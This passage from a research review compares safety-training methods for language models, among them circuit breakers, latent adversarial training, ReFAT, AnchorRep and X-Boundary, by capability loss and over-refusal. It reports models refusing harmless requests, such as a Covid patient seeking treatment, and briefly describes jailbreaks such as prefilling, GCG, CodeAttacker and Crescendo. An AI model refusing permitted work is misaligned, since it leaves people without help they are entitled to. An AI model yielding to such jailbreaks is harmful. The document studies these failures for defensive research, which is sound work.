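| Attack success, prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Attack success, GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. GCG is an automated search for a string of characters that makes the model comply.

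The full method lowered the base model's MMLU score by 2.5 points, about four times the 0.6-point drop from circuit breakers. The standard error is 0.9 points, so the loss is probably real but its size is uncertain. Refusal training alone provided much of the safety against prefilling and GCG attacks without a measurable loss. Adding the adversaries to refusal training roughly halved the success rate of prefilling and cut that of GCG by about three quarters, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points.

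The researchers found little of the expected over-refusal on their own test. They had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-chat originally complied with 97.6% of these requests, compared with 93.6% after refusal training and 96.2% with both adversaries added. The last two figures have standard errors of 3.5 and 1.6 points, so the apparent recovery could be chance. The phrase search would also miss evasive or garbled answers.

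The Llama-3 results can't separate the effect of the latent adversary from that of the input adversary. For Llama-2, Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a version with only the input adversary. Adding the latent adversary improved scores on two of the three measures of general performance. Compliance with harmless requests, one of the two, rose from 94.4% to 96.2%, a difference that could be chance. Three other experiments in the same paper also add latent perturbations to a method with few other changes.

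| Base method and aim | Change in MMLU from adding latent perturbations |
|---|---|
| Contrastive fine-tuning, to remove knowledge of Harry Potter | −1.7 points |
| RMU, to remove hazardous biology and cyber knowledge | −1.2 points |
| Preference training, to remove hidden triggers for harmful behaviour | a loss of less than 1 point |

General capability fell by less than 2 points in these three experiments. Gradient ascent, which removes knowledge by making the text to be forgotten less probable, did better on every measure with latent perturbations than without them.

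The size of the measured loss depends on the benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the unlearned models on AGIEval, a set of questions from university entrance and professional exams. RMU alone lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 39.5% to 35.8%. Adding the latent perturbations lowered it by another 2.1 points, to 33.7%, compared with a further drop of 1.2 points on MMLU.

In return, the model retained less of its hazardous knowledge, and that knowledge was harder to restore by fine-tuning. The score on WMDP's cyber questions fell from 28.4% to 24.4%, about what guessing would give. After repeated fine-tuning on only two examples from the forget set, the biology score recovered to 50.3% with RMU alone and to 43.0% with latent perturbations, against 62.5% in the original model. The knowledge was therefore still easy to restore, even with the perturbations.

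### The higher price of resisting later fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. Tamper-resistant training is meant to prevent this by simulating fine-tuning attacks during training and adding a tamper-resistance loss, so that the safeguard still works after an attack. Its retain loss combines next-token prediction with a penalty on the distance between the new and original representations of retained text.

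*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes the method and tests it on Llama-3-8B in three hazardous domains. The attack column gives the average accuracy on hazardous questions after fine-tuning attacks. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Domain | MMLU after training, % | Hazardous questions after attack, % |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 54.7 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 56.5 | 27.1 |
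| Cybersecurity | 60.7 | 28.6 |

Zou and colleagues measured 65.6% on MMLU for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Sheshadri and colleagues measured 63.8%. Models given tamper-resistant training scored roughly 3 to 11 points lower, depending on the domain. This estimate is rough because the papers ran the benchmark differently. Even so, the loss for biology and chemistry is far larger than any MMLU loss in the circuit breaker results.

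The larger capability loss makes sense because tamper resistance is harder to achieve. A circuit breaker only has to disrupt harmful representations at the model's current weights, even if a few steps of fine-tuning would restore them. A tamper-resistant model needs weights that withstand many different attacks, and presumably fewer such weights lie close to the original model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* still describes the retained scores as high, since no other method in its comparison both preserved general capabilities well and kept harmful ones from largely recovering after attack.

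Whether 10 points on MMLU is too much to lose depends on how the developer plans to release the model. A company that keeps its weights private doesn't need protection against outsiders changing them. For a developer of open models, a circuit breaker that someone can remove with further training may be worth little, even if it barely lowers benchmark scores.

### An independent test of circuit breakers

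The evidence for circuit breakers so far comes from their inventors. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check, comparing five defences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct using tasks in propositional logic, arithmetic, probability, calculus and graduate-level mathematics, plus questions about American football.

Circuit breakers reduced accuracy slightly, which broadly supports the 2024 claim. Three defences that don't change the model's weights had little or no effect on accuracy. Two check the request or the model's internal activity for signs of harm, and the third adds a safety reminder to the prompt. Aligner, which has a second model rewrite the answers, reduced accuracy more because it sometimes turned correct answers into wrong ones.

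Xu and colleagues attribute the small drop in capability to the careful design of the circuit breaker training objective. The loss ablation on Mistral makes that plausible, but their own experiment doesn't test it, since they didn't compare circuit breakers trained with different training losses.

Their safety results are less favourable than those from 2024. They report how much each defence reduces an attack's success rate, and the last column below applies that reduction to the undefended Llama-3 model's rate.

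| Attack | Undefended, % | Reduction, % | With circuit breakers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive, an optimised prompt | 97.0 | 89.7 | 10 |
| CodeAttacker, a request disguised as a coding task | 57.5 | 28.7 | 41 |
| ActorBreaker, a gradual approach over several turns | 68.0 | 24.3 | 51 |

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations, so the ActorBreaker result doesn't contradict them. But CodeAttacker uses a single prompt and still succeeded about 41% of the time. In independent tests, circuit breakers have continued to cause only a small loss of capability, but they protect against some newer attacks much less well than the average attack success rate of 3.8% suggests.

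### What multiple-choice tests miss

Five of the six benchmarks in the circuit breaker average are multiple choice, and only GSM8K requires the model to write out an answer. Multiple-choice scores can miss large differences in conversational ability. Zou and colleagues' comparison included R2D2, a Mistral model that Zou, Phan and others had trained against GCG attacks in earlier work. R2D2 scored higher than Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 on MMLU (61.3% against 59.1%) but much lower on MT-Bench (6.00 against 7.60). Adversarial training may not explain the whole gap, because R2D2 had a different training history from the instruct model.

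Coding and tool calling might reveal losses that both kinds of test miss. There is little evidence on this for circuit breakers, because Zou and colleagues report no separate coding benchmark. The agent they tested on function calling had ordinary function calls in its retain set, so we can't infer from its good score how the standard circuit breaker model would do.

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) describe a newer method that adds a small component to a finished model while people use it and leaves the original weights unchanged. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations illustrating the principles in Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. They trained the component on these texts and a control component on similar texts about careful work, without ethical content. They then subtracted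 the control from the first component to remove effects common to both.

The component is either a LoRA adapter, as in circuit breaker training, or a steering component that adds vectors to the model's representations with a strength that depends on the text. Both are trained with ordinary next-token prediction, without a harmful set or a retain set.

Lowet and Kurzeja tested both forms on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from 2026. The table gives the original scores and the changes in percentage points, averaged over three training runs where there was more than one. BigCodeBench tests programming, and BFCL is the function-calling benchmark that Zou and colleagues used. Refusal steering is a simpler method that adds one fixed vector associated with refusing.

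| | MMLU | GSM8K | BigCodeBench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score, % | 73.8 | 96.2 | 45.8 | 78.3 |
| Refusal steering | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| Constitutional adapter, steering | −2.9 | −4.6 | −7.7 | −13.1 |
| Constitutional adapter, LoRA | −4.2 | −2.2 | −20.8 | −14.3 |
| Control texts only, steering | −4.7 | −1.7 | −8.4 | −33.4 |
| Control texts only, LoRA | −2.9 | 0.0 | −6.6 | −9.8 |

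Lowet and Kurzeja describe the loss on MMLU and GSM8K as little to none. This slightly understates the loss for the LoRA version, which dropped between 4.0 and 4.4 points on MMLU in all three runs, with margins of 2.4. The losses in coding and tool calling, which neither benchmark measures, are much larger. The LoRA version lost almost half of its original coding score.

Safety content can't be the only cause of the loss, because training on the control texts alone, which contain no ethical lessons, also hurt coding and tool calling. With steering, the control component hurt tool calling far more than the final adapter did. Some of the loss thus seems to come from fine-tuning on stories and advice, which may make a model less likely to follow the rigid formats that programs and function calls require. Other safety methods could cause the same loss if their training texts look nothing like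 code.

These numbers shouldn't be applied to circuit breakers, because constitutional adapters have no retain loss to hold the model's representations in place. But with circuit breakers too, a small change in MMLU doesn't guarantee a small change in coding or tool use.

Providers can also adjust the strength of constitutional adapters for each conversation, which they can't do with methods that change the model's weights, such as circuit breakers. At the default strength, the adapters raised the defence rate against multi-turn attacks by about 30 points and increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. A provider could turn the adapter up when a user seemed to be attempting a jailbreak and leave it off for someone debugging a spreadsheet.

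### Long answers and reasoning models

A single wrong character can break a program or function call, while a conversational answer with a clumsy word is still useful. If training added a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, a one-letter answer would fail 0.1% more often, which no benchmark would detect. A 200-token program would have an 18% chance of containing at least one such mistake.

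The same arithmetic is more worrying for reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Over 5,000 tokens, the chance of avoiding every such mistake would be less than 1%. The real situation can't be that bad, because a reasoning model can notice and correct a mistake, and many mistakes don't affect the conclusion. Still, damage too small to show up on MMLU could plausibly matter over thousands of tokens.

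The retain data may make this worse. UltraChat doesn't contain long chains of reasoning, so it may do little to protect the representations a model uses in the middle of a long proof. An obvious remedy would be to add reasoning traces to the retain set, as Zou and colleagues did with function calls for their agent.

The circuit breaker and latent adversarial training results above come from Llama and Mistral models that answer without a long reasoning stage, so they can't show how this kind of training affects long reasoning. Lowet and Kurzeja tested this more directly by running GSM8K with Qwen's thinking mode on, partly to check whether their adapters damaged its chain of thought. The steering version lost between 2.1 and 6.2 points in its three runs and the LoRA version between 0.8 and 3.0, with margins of error of roughly 4 to 5 points.

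GSM8K is also too easy to be a good test here. Qwen originally solved 96.2% of the problems, so it could probably make a mistake on most of them and still recover. A better experiment would apply circuit breakers or RMU to a reasoning model, with and without reasoning traces in the retain set, and test it on mathematics problems that the original model solves about half the time. Comparing its accuracy on short and long solutions would show whether the damage grows with the length of the reasoning.

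## How often do the trained models refuse harmless requests?

Circuit breakers add few refusals on ordinary requests but many on harmless requests that sound dangerous. In the two 2024 tests that provide most of the evidence, refusals rose by 4 percentage points on the first kind of request and by 34.5 on the second. These results led to a disagreement about how much the method reduces a model's usefulness.

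### Ordinary requests

Zou and colleagues counted refusals on their sample of 500 real requests from WildChat.

| Model | Refused, % | Refused, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.2 | 11 |
| Llama-3 with circuit breakers | 6.2 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Mistral with circuit breakers | 3.4 | 17 |
| Mistral trained against GCG attacks (R2D2) | 10.6 | 53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.6 | 103 |

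The rise for Llama-3 is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Mistral's rise of seven requests could easily be noise. The scoring was, if anything, stricter for the circuit breaker models, because Zou and colleagues applied the perplexity check only to those models and searched the other models' answers only for refusal phrases.

Zou and colleagues stress that both circuit breaker models refused far less often than Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model. A second test showed that this comparison is a poor guide to over-refusal.

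Confirm Labs, a research group, ran five models, including the circuit breaker version of Llama-3 released by Zou and colleagues, on 200 WildChat requests and a sample of OR-Bench prompts.

| Model | Refused on WildChat, % | Refused on OR-Bench, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.5 | 4 |
| Llama-3 with circuit breakers | 9 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 4.5 |
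| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 1.5 |

On WildChat, refusals rose by 3.5 points, close to the 4 points that Zou and colleagues found. The rise is only seven refusals in 200 requests, which would mean little on its own, but the two samples gave similar results.

The tester at Confirm Labs then read every WildChat request that at least one of the five models had refused. Most of the gap between Claude and GPT-4o came from deliberate policy. For example, Claude declined to write fan fiction about copyrighted characters, which GPT-4o wrote. In other cases Claude asked for clarification, or told a user who took it for an OpenAI model that it was Claude. GPT-4o, which judged the answers, also mislabelled some answers as refusals. The 20.6% for Claude 3 Opus is therefore a poor measure of how easily the model mistakes a harmless request for a dangerous one. On OR-Bench, which tests for that mistake, it refused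 less than a quarter as often as Llama-3 with circuit breakers.

### Requests that sound dangerous

The full *OR-Bench* collection has about 80,000 prompts, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's page. There is some reason to trust it as a measure of over-refusal. *OR-Bench* (2024) finds that its results match developers' own reports of less over-refusal in Llama-3 than in earlier Llama models, and of an improvement in Claude 3.5. The results conflict with Anthropic's claim that Claude 3 had already improved. In the Confirm Labs sample, over-refusal also fell from 9% for Claude 3 Opus to 4.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

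The small rise on WildChat and the large rise on OR-Bench can both be right, because the two collections contain different mixtures of requests. Suppose a share $p$ of ordinary traffic resembles OR-Bench. The overall rise in refusals is then

$$\Delta_{\text{traffic}} = p\,\Delta_{\text{near}} + (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{far}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{near}}$ is the rise on requests that sound dangerous and $\Delta_{\text{far}}$ is the rise on all others. If circuit breakers added no refusals at all on the others, a rise of 34.5 points on OR-Bench and 3.5 points on WildChat would mean that about 10% of WildChat requests resemble OR-Bench prompts.

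That seems like a lot for non-toxic requests, so the model probably also refuses a few that sound innocent. Still, the tester had the impression that the extra refusals on WildChat were of the same kind as those on OR-Bench. One user asked for two websites with free ebooks. The original Llama-3 recommended Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, but the circuit breaker version refused, perhaps because free downloads suggest piracy.

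Who uses the model determines which of the two numbers matters more. An extra refusal in every 25 or 30 requests is a nuisance in a general assistant that mostly drafts emails. The OR-Bench number is probably the better guide for a service that advises people about drugs or helps administrators secure their networks, because a large share of its requests will sound dangerous.

Training on the XSTest prompts in the circuit breaker retain set evidently didn't teach the model a general distinction between harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, since it still refused 38.5% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. The XSTest prompts may have helped somewhat, but Confirm Labs didn't run OR-Bench on a version trained without them, so we can't tell how much.

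### What the extra refusals mean

The tester suspected that circuit breakers had made Llama-3 pay more attention to single alarming words and less to the request as a whole. Adding a phrase such as "without breaking the law" to a harmless request produced many mistaken refusals. In one example, a user with Covid who could barely breathe asked for help getting treatment without breaking the law, and the model refused. Another user said a neighbour was a drug dealer who liked big guns and explosives. The original Llama-3 responded with sympathy, while the circuit breaker version said it couldn't give guidance on illegal or harmful activities, although the user hadn't asked for any.

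These examples show that an alarming word can be enough to trigger a refusal. However, other people who discussed the results pointed out that the model also refuses harmful requests without any such words, such as a question about how to put one's boss to sleep forever, and harmful requests translated into French. These refusals rule out the simplest explanation, that the training turned the model into a word filter. They are otherwise fairly weak evidence about what circuit breakers do, because the original Llama-3 might refuse the same requests.

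A more basic objection is that some of these refusals might be reasonable. If someone asks how to install Python "without unauthorized access", a developer might not mind a refusal, because people with innocent purposes rarely phrase the question that way. Some OR-Bench prompts are odd in the same way. I still think over-refusal is a problem, because the person with Covid isn't suspicious at all. The developer of Llama-3 had also already decided roughly how cautious the model should be, and circuit breaker training made it refuse another third of the sample without anyone choosing that change.

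The tester replied that where the line for refusal is set also affects how good the defence looks. Part of the fall in attack success might therefore come from the model being more cautious in general, and only the rest from it recognising harm better.

Some current models refuse nearly all dangerous requests without reliably distinguishing them from harmless ones. On *RefusalBench*, which tests leading models with biology prompts, nine models refuse at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts. The share of benign prompts they refuse ranges from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. The test's main score is Youden's J, the share of dangerous prompts that a model refuses minus the share of benign prompts that it refuses. Grok's J is therefore at least 92 points, and Kimi's is at most 9.

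We can make a similar rough calculation for circuit breakers on Llama-3. Averaged over the tests that Zou and colleagues ran, the model resisted 61.9% of attacks without circuit breakers and 96.2% with them.

| Harmless requests | J before, points | J after, points |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (Zou and colleagues) | 59.7 | 90.0 |
| OR-Bench (Confirm Labs) | 57.9 | 57.7 |

Circuit breakers look like a large improvement when the harmless prompts are ordinary requests, but when those prompts sound dangerous, the gain in safety and the loss in helpfulness cancel almost exactly. This calculation mixes results from different judges and treats one successful attack as being as bad as one needless refusal, which few developers would accept. Still, it shows that the choice of harmless prompts can determine whether a defence seems to have improved the model or only made it more cautious.

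It is better to compare defences that refuse equally often. Zou and colleagues did this with *harmfulness probes*, small classifiers that check the original model's representations as it writes and replace the answer with a refusal if they classify any token as harmful. They set the probes' threshold so that the model would refuse WildChat requests about as often as with circuit breakers. The attack success rates are averages over five settings, one of which is plain requests without an attack.

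| Defence | Llama-3: refused on WildChat, % | Llama-3: attack success, % | Mistral: refused on WildChat, % | Mistral: attack success, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 32.6 | 2.0 | 80.6 |
| Linear probe | 6.2 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 19.0 |
| Probe with two hidden layers | 6.2 | 6.8 | 3.6 | 14.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 6.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 11.2 |

At equal refusal rates on WildChat, circuit breakers stopped more attacks than either probe, so a lower threshold for refusing can't explain all of their advantage. The comparison even favours the probes in one respect, because the attackers didn't know about them and didn't try to evade them. But refusal rates could still differ on OR-Bench. If the probes refused only 10% of OR-Bench prompts, a developer might well prefer them despite the weaker protection. Repeating the comparison with OR-Bench would take little work and would address the tester's objection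 more directly.

### Refusal feature adversarial training

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, report much smaller changes with a method they call ReFAT. It builds on the *refusal feature*, the difference between the average representations of harmful and harmless requests at a layer $l$:

$$\mathbf{r}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h^{(l)}(x)$$

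Here $h^{(l)}(x)$ is the representation of the last token of request $x$. Yu and colleagues found that four different jailbreaks all push harmful requests against this direction, which makes the requests look harmless to the model. ReFAT imitates this push by removing the refusal feature from the representations of some harmful requests and training the model to refuse them anyway. On harmless requests, it leaves the representations unchanged and trains the model to answer. ReFAT is a form of latent adversarial training, but it avoids the compute-heavy search for the worst perturbation by using a fixed formula to recalculate the perturbation every four steps.

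The training data included 150 safe prompts from XSTest, and Yu and colleagues tested the model on 100 others. This is close to the split suggested earlier for circuit breakers. The table gives the share of those 100 prompts that each model complied with. The number in brackets is the average success rate of four prompt-based attacks.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, % | Mistral-7B, % | Gemma-7B, % |
|---|---|---|---|
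| Original model | 97.2 (16.6) | 92.4 (70.9) | 89.2 (34.8) |
| Refusal training | 96.4 (16.5) | 88.4 (41.6) | 88.4 (26.5) |
| R2D2 | 90.2 (12.4) | 80.0 (27.2) | – |
| Continuous adversarial training | 96.6 (9.2) | 83.6 (27.0) | 87.9 (12.0) |
| Latent adversarial training | 98.0 (9.0) | – | – |
| ReFAT | 97.6 (7.8) | 88.4 (18.4) | 88.7 (9.2) |

Continuous adversarial training perturbs the vectors that enter the first layer. For latent adversarial training, Yu and colleagues used the Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. The averages exclude a fifth attack, which removes the refusal feature directly, because ReFAT trains against that attack.

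The most informative comparison is between ReFAT and refusal training, which uses the same data but doesn't perturb the model's representations. On Mistral, both trained models complied with 88.4% of the harmless prompts, 4 percentage points fewer than the original model, but attacks succeeded less than half as often against ReFAT. The extra over-refusal therefore seems to come from teaching the model to refuse, and perturbing its representations made it safer without increasing over-refusal further. On Llama-3 and Gemma, ReFAT barely changed compliance.

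With only 100 prompts, most of these differences are within the margin of error. For Mistral, the standard error of a difference is between 4 and 5 points, so only the drop for R2D2 is clearly outside that margin. R2D2 also refused most often on WildChat among the open models. The compliance scores are somewhat uncertain for another reason, since they average the verdicts of three judge models trained to recognise harmful answers rather than refusals.

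The test prompts also come from the same collection as the 150 training prompts, so the good scores may partly reflect training on prompts of a similar style. Circuit-breaker training also included XSTest in its retain set, yet the resulting models still had a large over-refusal problem on OR-Bench. Showing that ReFAT avoids over-refusal better than circuit breakers would require testing both on prompts unlike those in either method's training data.

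### AnchorRep

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) did use an independent set of prompts in *AnchorRep*, and found that the same method reduced refusals in one model and increased them in another. AnchorRep is included here because it trains a LoRA adapter that the developer can merge into the weights. It is meant to stop jailbreaks developed on one open model from working on another. Since these attacks seem to exploit similarities between models, training pushes the model's representations of harmful prompts away from those of a second, frozen model, the anchor.

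The two models' vectors may differ in length, so the loss can't compare them directly. It compares how each model relates the prompts to one another. For a batch of $N$ prompts, let $\mathbf{X}_1$ and $\mathbf{X}_2$ hold the two models' representations, one prompt per row. The matrices $\mathbf{X}_1\mathbf{X}_1^\top$ and $\mathbf{X}_2\mathbf{X}_2^\top$ list how similar each pair of prompts is, and $\mathbf{K}_1$ and $\mathbf{K}_2$ are the same matrices after centring. The measure, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), is

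$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf{K}_1\mathbf{K}_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf{K}_1\mathbf{K}_1)\,\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf{K}_2\mathbf{K}_2)}}$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. CKA is 1 when both models arrange the prompts in the same pattern and 0 when the patterns have nothing in common. The full loss adds terms that pull harmful prompts toward refusal and keep the model's representations and output probabilities on harmless prompts close to the original's. The harmless data include 200 XSTest prompts.

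To measure over-refusal, Wertheizer and colleagues used 500 prompts from FalseReject, none of which appear in the training data.

| Model | Refused before, % | Refused after, % | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 18.0 | 10.0 | −8.0 |
| Phi-3-medium-14B | 29.6 | 24.6 | −5.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 39.6 | 35.2 | −4.4 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 34.6 | 35.6 | +1.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 23.6 | 36.4 | +12.8 |

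The changes for Mistral and Vicuna are roughly four times their standard errors, and the other three could be noise. After training, jailbreaks from other models succeeded at most 1.1% of the time against any of the five models. A developer applying the method to a new model would therefore have good reason to expect it to resist these attacks, but little idea whether it would refuse more or fewer harmless requests.

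Even for a single model, the answer can depend on the benchmark. Wertheizer and colleagues also tested on OR-Bench Hard, a subset of 1,320 prompts. They say that the FalseReject changes for Mistral and Vicuna go in the same direction as those on OR-Bench. This is true for Vicuna, whose refusals there rose by 6.1 points, but Mistral's refusals rose by 4.1 points on OR-Bench Hard and fell by 8.0 on FalseReject. Chance is unlikely to explain either of Mistral's changes.

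The same researchers retrained four older methods on their own data and tested them on OR-Bench Hard. RepBend and CRL are newer methods related to circuit breakers, and they also train on representations. The table includes the share of answers that an automatic detector flagged as gibberish.

| Method | Llama-3: refused, % | Llama-3: garbled, % | Mistral: refused, % | Mistral: garbled, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
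| Original model | 66.0 | 0 | 22.1 | 0 |
| Circuit breakers | 17.4 | 77.1 | 19.7 | 22.1 |
| RMU | 66.0 | 0.1 | 22.3 | 0.4 |
| RepBend | 75.2 | 0.1 | 32.0 | 10.0 |
| CRL | 64.8 | 28.4 | 39.7 | 33.6 |
| AnchorRep | 58.3 | 0 | 26.2 | 0 |

Circuit breakers cut Llama-3's refusal rate from 66.0% to 17.4%, but more than three quarters of its answers were gibberish. Counting only refusals can therefore make a model look much more helpful when it has become less helpful.

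These numbers come from a different circuit breaker model than the one Confirm Labs tested. Wertheizer and colleagues applied the loss at layers 18 to 30 instead of 10 and 20, and took both the harmful and the retain set from WildGuardMix, a different collection of prompts. The training data could explain some of the garbling, since garbled answers rose from 0% to 29% when they trained AnchorRep on Mistral with borderline prompts from WildGuardMix instead of XSTest. This OR-Bench subset is also harder. The original Llama-3 refused 66.0% of its prompts, compared with 4% of the Confirm Labs sample, so scores from the two versions of OR-Bench are not comparable.

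RMU left refusals almost unchanged, which makes sense for a method that aims to remove knowledge. It also gave Mistral hardly any protection. Attacks optimised on the model itself succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 77% without a defence.

AnchorRep's low refusal rates depend on careful tuning. Wertheizer and colleagues varied one loss weight at a time on Mistral and measured the change from the original model.

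| Setting | Change in refusals on OR-Bench Hard, points | Change in MT-Bench | Success of attacks from other models, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| As chosen (CKA weight 0.7) | +4.4 | +0.07 | 1.5 |
| CKA weight 0 | +32.4 | −0.29 | 0.0 |
| CKA weight 0.18 | +76.4 | −1.42 | 0.0 |
| CKA weight 0.35 | +50.9 | −1.54 | 0.0 |
| CKA weight 1.4 | +49.0 | −2.34 | 0.5 |
| No penalty for changed output on harmless prompts | +77.9 | −5.34 | 0.0 |

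Removing the output penalty made the model refuse every prompt. Halving or doubling the CKA weight raised the refusal rate by about 50 percentage points. Attack success stayed between 0% and 1.5% in all these variants, so a developer who tuned the weights by attack success alone could barely distinguish a usable model from one that refuses nearly everything on a sensitive subject.

The refusal rate also changes erratically as the CKA weight increases, and each setting was trained only once, so some of this may be variation between runs. The chosen setting was the only one tried that stayed within the researchers' limits for refusals, garbling and MT-Bench. Its OR-Bench score would tend to be somewhat worse on a repeat, because it was picked as the best of many noisy results. FalseReject doesn't appear among those limits, so it is probably a fairer test of AnchorRep. Results on it ranged from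 an 8-point improvement for Mistral to a 12.8-point loss for Vicuna.

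## Why are harmless requests caught, and can training prevent it?

Lu and colleagues attribute over-refusal to training that moves harmful representations and, with them, the harmless ones nearby, as the rotating plane illustrated earlier. On their account, the trained model refuses both the question about how meth harms the body and requests for instructions on making the drug because their representations are close together. This could also explain why single alarming words triggered refusals in Confirm Labs' tests, since such a word may move a harmless request's representation closer to those of harmful ones.

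If this account is right, a developer could reduce over-refusal by training the model to separate its representations of harmful requests from those of similar harmless ones. Lu and colleagues designed X-Boundary to do this.

### How X-Boundary works

X-Boundary keeps the two circuit breaker losses and adds a separation loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_\theta(x_{\text{ref}}),\, h_0(x_b))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = c_e\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} + c_r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + c_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}}$$

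Here $x_{\text{ref}}$ is a harmful request followed by a refusal, and $x_b$ is a boundary-safe request followed by a helpful answer. As before, $h_0$ is the original model's representation and $h_\theta$ is the representation of the model being trained.

| Loss | Data | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Erase | harmful requests with harmful answers, both single-turn and multi-turn | turns their representations at right angles to the originals |
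| Retain | UltraChat conversations, boundary-safe requests with helpful answers, and refusals of harmful requests | keeps their representations in place |
| Separation | boundary-safe requests with helpful answers, paired with refusals of harmful requests | turns the refusals at right angles to the boundary-safe texts |

The single-turn harmful examples come from Zou and colleagues. For the multi-turn ones, Lu and colleagues took harmful conversations from an existing dataset, generated answers with a DeepSeek chat model and kept those that a classifier labeled harmful. They also took up to 500 boundary-safe prompts from OR-Bench and generated the answers with GPT-4o.

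The separation loss moves refusals, rather than harmful answers, away from boundary-safe texts. The erase loss drives harmful representations from their old positions while the retain loss holds refusals in place, so Lu and colleagues expect most harmful representations to end up near the refusals. Moving the refusals should therefore move the harmful representations too.

The separation loss partly conflicts with the retain loss, which penalizes any movement of the refusals. Suppose a boundary-safe text is at (3, 4) and a refusal is at (4, 3). Turning the refusal to (4, −3) lowers the separation loss from 0.96 to 0 but moves the refusal 6 units. On Llama-3, the separation weight falls from 10 to 4 over 180 steps while the retain weight rises from 0 to 6. With these weights, the move lowers the total loss only during roughly the first 40 steps. Training evidently reaches some compromise in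 the real model, since Lu and colleagues report that the angle between refusals and boundary-safe texts grew.

### The comparison on three models

Lu and colleagues compared X-Boundary with circuit breakers and three methods that compute their loss from the model's output. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. Gradient ascent makes harmful answers less likely.

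They used three multi-turn attacks. In ActorAttack, the attacker approaches the harmful topic through related people and things. In RedQueen, the attacker claims to want to prevent harm, and in Crescendo, the requests escalate gradually. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of harmless prompts that were refused.

| Model and training | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench | PHTest |
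|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B**, original | 58.5 | 25.0 | 34.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 13.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 27.2 | 42.3 | 22.0 | 57.3 |
| DPO | 17.5 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 28.3 | 17.3 | 41.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 38.5 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 35.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 23.6 | 27.7 | 36.0 | 52.0 |
| X-Boundary | 16.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 28.7 |
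| **Qwen2.5-7B**, original | 76.0 | 39.5 | 62.0 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 57.7 | 29.3 | 53.7 |
| DPO | 38.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 21.6 | 25.7 | 11.7 | 32.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 38.0 | 21.0 | 12.0 | 58.4 | 70.0 | 67.7 | 85.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 15.5 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 20.6 | 26.0 | 34.0 | 43.7 |
| X-Boundary | 17.5 | 7.5 | 16.0 | 10.4 | 16.7 | 5.3 | 15.0 |
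| **Mistral-7B**, original | 70.0 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.3 | 13.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.5 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 53.6 | 42.0 | 29.3 | 58.7 |
| DPO | 44.5 | 19.0 | 28.0 | 25.2 | 38.7 | 20.3 | 37.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 38.4 | 50.7 | 35.7 | 71.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 15.0 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 45.2 | 32.3 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| X-Boundary | 16.0 | 13.5 | 14.0 | 19.2 | 23.3 | 10.3 | 26.3 |

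On Llama-3, ActorAttack succeeded equally often against circuit breakers and X-Boundary, but X-Boundary refused fewer harmless prompts. It refused 8.0% of OR-Bench prompts and 28.7% of PHTest prompts, compared with 36.0% and 52.0% for circuit breakers. These differences are far too large to be noise. X-Boundary still refused about twice as many PHTest prompts as the original model did.

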